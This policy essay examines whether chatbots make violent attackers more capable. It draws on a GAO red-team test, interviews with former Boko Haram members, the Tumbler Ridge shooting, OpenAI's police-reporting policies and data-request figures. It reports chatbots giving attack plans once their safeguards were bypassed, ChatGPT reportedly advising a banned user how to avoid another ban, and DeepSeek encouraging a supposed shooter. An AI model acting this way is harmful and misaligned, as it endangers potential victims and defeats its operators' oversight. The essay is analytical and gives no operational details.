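The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, ran a smaller and more realistic test in spring 2026. Its staff covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two provided information for a vehicle bomb, one for a drone attack on the electrical grid, and one for an attack on the grid with firearms. Each took less than 12 hours. All four chatbots at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate.

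The result is striking partly because the attackers in both Las Vegas and Palm Springs used vehicle bombs. But GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", and said the danger was how quickly chatbots assembled it, within hours instead of "weeks or months". Its summary describes no parallel trial with a search engine, so the longer period looks like an estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the time saved is large, and sceptics who dismiss efficiency as a minor benefit would need to explain why.

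Getting these plans also took persistence. One company told the agency that, of more than 300 prompts it had received, a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and the rest to attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Each chatbot was tested only once, so the results don't show how often a less determined person would succeed. The investigators relied on research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were viable, and a novice is unlikely to have that kind of help. All four companies told the agency that their products had improved since the test.

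### What former Boko Haram members reported

Neither experiment involved people who had carried out attacks, but Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed some in northeast Nigeria. After 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, she concluded that both of its main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions (HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). The factions had specialised units and internal training for using AI. In a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, Juelich wrote that AI had "aided in attack planning, weapons troubleshooting, and the design of explosive devices".

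This is probably the most serious evidence against the sceptics. Glazzard and his co-authors, writing before the study came out, found many of the feared uses hypothetical, but people in the study described them as routine. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If he was right, chatbots can replace some of the practical experience that the Islamic State lost in Mosul.

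He may have been wrong. The interviews record what former members remembered and believed, not whether a tool actually made a bomb better. Boko Haram also had weapons, experienced fighters and trainers, which a lone attacker in Nevada or California would lack.

The study also challenges the assumption behind the invented table that experts gain little because they already know most of what they need. An experienced group may gain more than a novice because its members can ask better questions, spot bad answers and test the good ones.

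### Tumbler Ridge

The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 is the hardest case to fit into this debate. OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as linked to potential violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later, the 18-year-old user allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which carries a summary of research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

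The chatbot could well have added almost no technical knowledge. People carried out school shootings long before chatbots existed, and such attacks don't require chemistry. The banned account also can't have helped in the last months before the attack. A sceptic could reasonably classify the case as one of chatbot use rather than added capability.

But a chatbot might also contribute without supplying technical knowledge. Hadley argues that for a person who is radicalising alone, many small nudges may matter more than the "single decisive disclosure" sceptics imagine, which turns someone who can't build a device into someone who can. A chatbot can settle a doubt, refine a reason for choosing a target, or give the user the sense that someone takes the plan seriously. ASIS International recounted a Finnish case from May 2025 in which a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan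 with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. He hardly needed instructions for using a knife, but the chatbot's replies may have kept him committed to the plan.

Some chatbots reply in an encouraging tone. When researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as teenagers planning violence, DeepSeek told one of them, "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Nobody knows whether such replies make anyone more likely to attack. Encouragement could count as uplift if "chance of success" in the definition included the chance that someone goes ahead at all, but there is no good way to estimate that from a chat log. Someone who talks to a chatbot about violence for months may be growing more determined because of it, or may have been determined from the start.

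The strongest criticism of OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is that its staff had seen signs of possible violence months earlier that the police had not seen. This criticism applies whether or not ChatGPT made the attacker more capable. Broekaert and Clarke wrote that the company had failed to act appropriately on the flagged logs. They suggested that the case may have led to a new feature, announced in April 2026, that offers support to ChatGPT users who show signs of radicalisation.

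The family of a critically wounded child has sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT allegedly told the shooter. If the case goes to trial, the chatbot's answers may become public, which did not happen after either of the 2025 bombings.

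## Why police draw attention to AI

Police rarely know whether a chatbot made an attacker more capable, but they may have good reasons to mention the chatbot anyway. They may want to warn other agencies, use the chat log as evidence, or get AI companies to report dangerous users. These reasons hold even if the chatbot didn't make the attacker more capable. But stronger safeguards and AI tools for the police are harder to justify if chatbots give criminals no real help.

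Officials have stated most of these reasons themselves. Critics also attribute unstated motives to them, such as institutional self-interest, which are much harder to check.

### Warnings and evidence

McMahill called the Las Vegas case "instructive" for other agencies. An investigator who knows that attackers consult chatbots will look for a chatbot app on a suspect's phone and ask the company for the account's records. Knowing this is useful even if a search engine would have given the suspect the same answers.

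Police may draw attention to AI because chat logs are useful evidence. This is an inference, since officials in the 2025 cases did not give it as their purpose in mentioning AI. However, the Palm Springs affidavit used Bartkus's query to help show what he wanted the ammonium nitrate for. People often tell a chatbot why they are asking, so a log can reveal more about intent than a list of search terms.

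Governments are asking for these records much more often. The 2025 figures below come from an OpenAI report on government requests, and the 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Content requests seek the conversations themselves, while non-content requests seek data such as account details.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
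| Non-content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

Content requests nearly doubled in half a year, and the other two types nearly tripled. The figures cover crimes of every kind, so they don't show how many requests concerned attacks. Some of the growth may be due to more people using ChatGPT. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests.

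Chat logs are also easier to obtain than many other records. Europol complains that end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, creates "investigative blind spots". The company that runs ChatGPT, however, can read its users' conversations. An attacker who asks a chatbot questions instead of asking an encrypted group chat may make the police's job easier.

### Reporting users to the police

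In 2023 Europol raised two questions about chatbots but answered neither. It asked whether stored conversations might expose sensitive personal information, and then whether people's use of chatbots to generate harmful content should "be reported to law enforcement authorities".

The Tumbler Ridge shooting made the question about reporting urgent. OpenAI's misuse detection systems had flagged the suspect's account about eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had then examined the account but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling the police.

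The letter also disclosed that the suspect had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. So the suspect may have kept using the chatbot after the ban, and it could have played some part in the last months before the attack.

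Much of the pressure on OpenAI came from politicians. The Logic reported that the Canadian government had threatened legislation unless the company made changes. At the ministers' request, O'Leary promised Canadian police direct contacts. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier, because a dangerous user might not mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the banned account to police. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

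Days later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the process. Automated systems flag an account, then trained staff read the conversation in context and pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. The company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to Gizmodo, an earlier version of the policy already let reviewers report imminent threats, so the main change was in how explicit a user had to be to be reported.

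Looser criteria will catch more dangerous users, but also more harmless ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detection system flags 90 of those 100, but also 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It will flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users will be planning an attack. Reviewers then have to find the 90 mostly from text, which is difficult because novelists and frightened people also write about violence.

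Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to the police or other authorities over 200 times. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support.

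One report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

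The Las Vegas police also released only the user's half of the conversation. A chatbot's missing replies could matter more to a living defendant, because they might show whether he was making a plan or playing out a fantasy that the chatbot had encouraged.

OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing particular figures. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has disclosed less about when it contacts the police. Brinsa (2026) wrote in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company had voluntarily reported two conversations within six weeks but had not published a threshold for doing so.

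Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and establish crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The attorney general of British Columbia, where the shooting happened, said the law couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

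The case for reporting depends on what users reveal about themselves, so it would be just as strong if the chatbot had refused to answer every question.

### Stronger safeguards

Europol's first recommendation in 2023 was to raise awareness of malicious uses, so that "any potential loopholes are discovered and closed as quickly as possible". It also thought police and groups that protect children online should be able to help companies improve their safeguards.

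Stronger safeguards do little good unless chatbots help attackers in some way. If an attacker can find the same instructions just as fast with a search engine, a refusal delays him by a few minutes and inconveniences people who had ordinary reasons to ask. But saving an attacker time can be enough, even if it isn't uplift in the strict sense. If GAO is right that a chatbot can reduce weeks of research to hours, a refusal he can't get around would take away a large advantage.

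After the Las Vegas bombing, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the information was already public, but it now gives that less weight. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere online. The Next Web's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) reported that ChatGPT will not describe which weapons an attacker used and how he got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

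This doesn't mean OpenAI has accepted that its chatbot makes attackers more capable. Refusing to compare how much harm attacks caused seems aimed more at people who admire earlier killers than at people who lack technical knowledge.

### Tools and data for the police

Europol also recommended in 2023 that officers learn to use LLMs, and suggested that police forces explore models trained on their own data, if they could protect fundamental rights. By 2026 it was more insistent, warning of a widening "velocity gap" that police had to overcome and writing that they "must adopt and integrate AI capabilities proactively".

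Police who argue that they need AI to keep pace with criminals assume that AI makes criminals faster. Europol has reasonable evidence of this for fraud, but much less for violent attacks. Police may also want AI for tasks unrelated to how criminals use it, such as searching thousands of messages on a seized phone.

Europol's requests for data have even less to do with chatbots. It complained of "restrictive or inadequate data retention policies", because companies have often deleted data by the time investigators ask for it. It wanted service providers to align what they keep and for how long. It also urged police to push for better "lawful access", meaning legal ways to obtain data from companies, and wrote that police "must secure access to the vast data held by online service providers".

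These requests may be justified, but the debate over them is much older than ChatGPT. The EU adopted a data retention directive in 2006, and its Court of Justice struck it down in 2014. Someone could agree with Europol that AI is expanding cybercrime and still oppose longer retention on privacy grounds, or support longer retention without worrying about AI.

### Institutional interest and news value

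Agencies that warn about a threat often ask for powers or resources to deal with it, so critics can reasonably suspect that self-interest shapes the warnings. Europol's Innovation Lab, which ran the 2023 workshops, exists because EU ministers called in 2019 for "strategic foresight on disruptive technologies". A unit with that job has an obvious reason to look for disruption and little reason to report that a new technology has changed nothing. This incentive doesn't show that the lab's staff exaggerated anything, though.

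The Palm Springs case is evidence against a simple version of this suspicion. The announcement of Park's arrest was an ideal opportunity for federal officials to promote AI as a threat, but they didn't do so.

News value probably explains some of the emphasis on AI, even when officials word their claims carefully. McMahill said Las Vegas was the first such incident he was aware of "on U.S. soil". By September 2026, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) said the police had described it as the "first known incident" of its kind, without mentioning the United States. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* called it the first known criminal use of ChatGPT "of such magnitude" in the country, adding a claim about scale that was not in McMahill's sentence.

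Earlier warnings from Europol, US intelligence agencies, academics and policymakers had also prepared people to see the case this way. The Counter Extremism Project noted that the academics and policymakers had worried about AI and extremism for years.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called one version of this process an "availability cascade". Repeating a claim makes it easier to recall, which makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. The researchers who applied affordance theory to generative AI worry that this could happen with AI and terrorism. They point to earlier alarms about cyberterrorism and about terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, the second of which helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation, while terrorists killed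 people with knives and vehicles during the same period.

### The cost of attention

The same researchers argue that time and money spent countering AI-enabled terrorism cannot go to other counterterrorism work, or to countering likelier and more damaging uses of AI by hostile states and organised criminals. Europol's figures give this some support, since lone attackers in the EU in 2025 mostly used blades. CSIS adds that analysts who look only at spectacular attacks may misunderstand how terrorist movements survive and grow. It expects AI to matter for propaganda, recruitment and keeping an organisation running, so a focus on bombs could also distract from these uses.

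The strength of the objection to police drawing attention to AI depends on what that attention leads to. Adding a sentence about AI to an affidavit takes almost no time or money. Training detectives to recover chat logs takes more, but it will also help them solve ordinary murders and frauds. The objection is strongest against new units, budgets and laws justified mainly by the claim that chatbots make attackers more capable.

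### Warning before there is proof

Police could reply that people may already have died by the time anyone proves uplift. Europol comes close to this argument when it writes that police must use AI to "anticipate, understand, and mitigate emerging threats". The Breaking Defense piece, which was not written by police, calls cases including Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge "the canaries in the coal mine".

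Police have good reason to speak before a case proves that a chatbot made an attacker more capable, since such proof may never come. Chatbots are also improving quickly, so what Livelsberger or Bartkus gained from one is a poor guide to what an attacker could gain now.

But the comparison with canaries assumes the point in dispute. A canary's collapse warned miners of gas because they knew it affected the bird first. A chat log on a bomber's phone shows that he used a very popular product, and police can warn about that without implying more. McMahill could have told other agencies to look for chat logs and said that his department didn't yet know whether ChatGPT had made any difference to the bomb.
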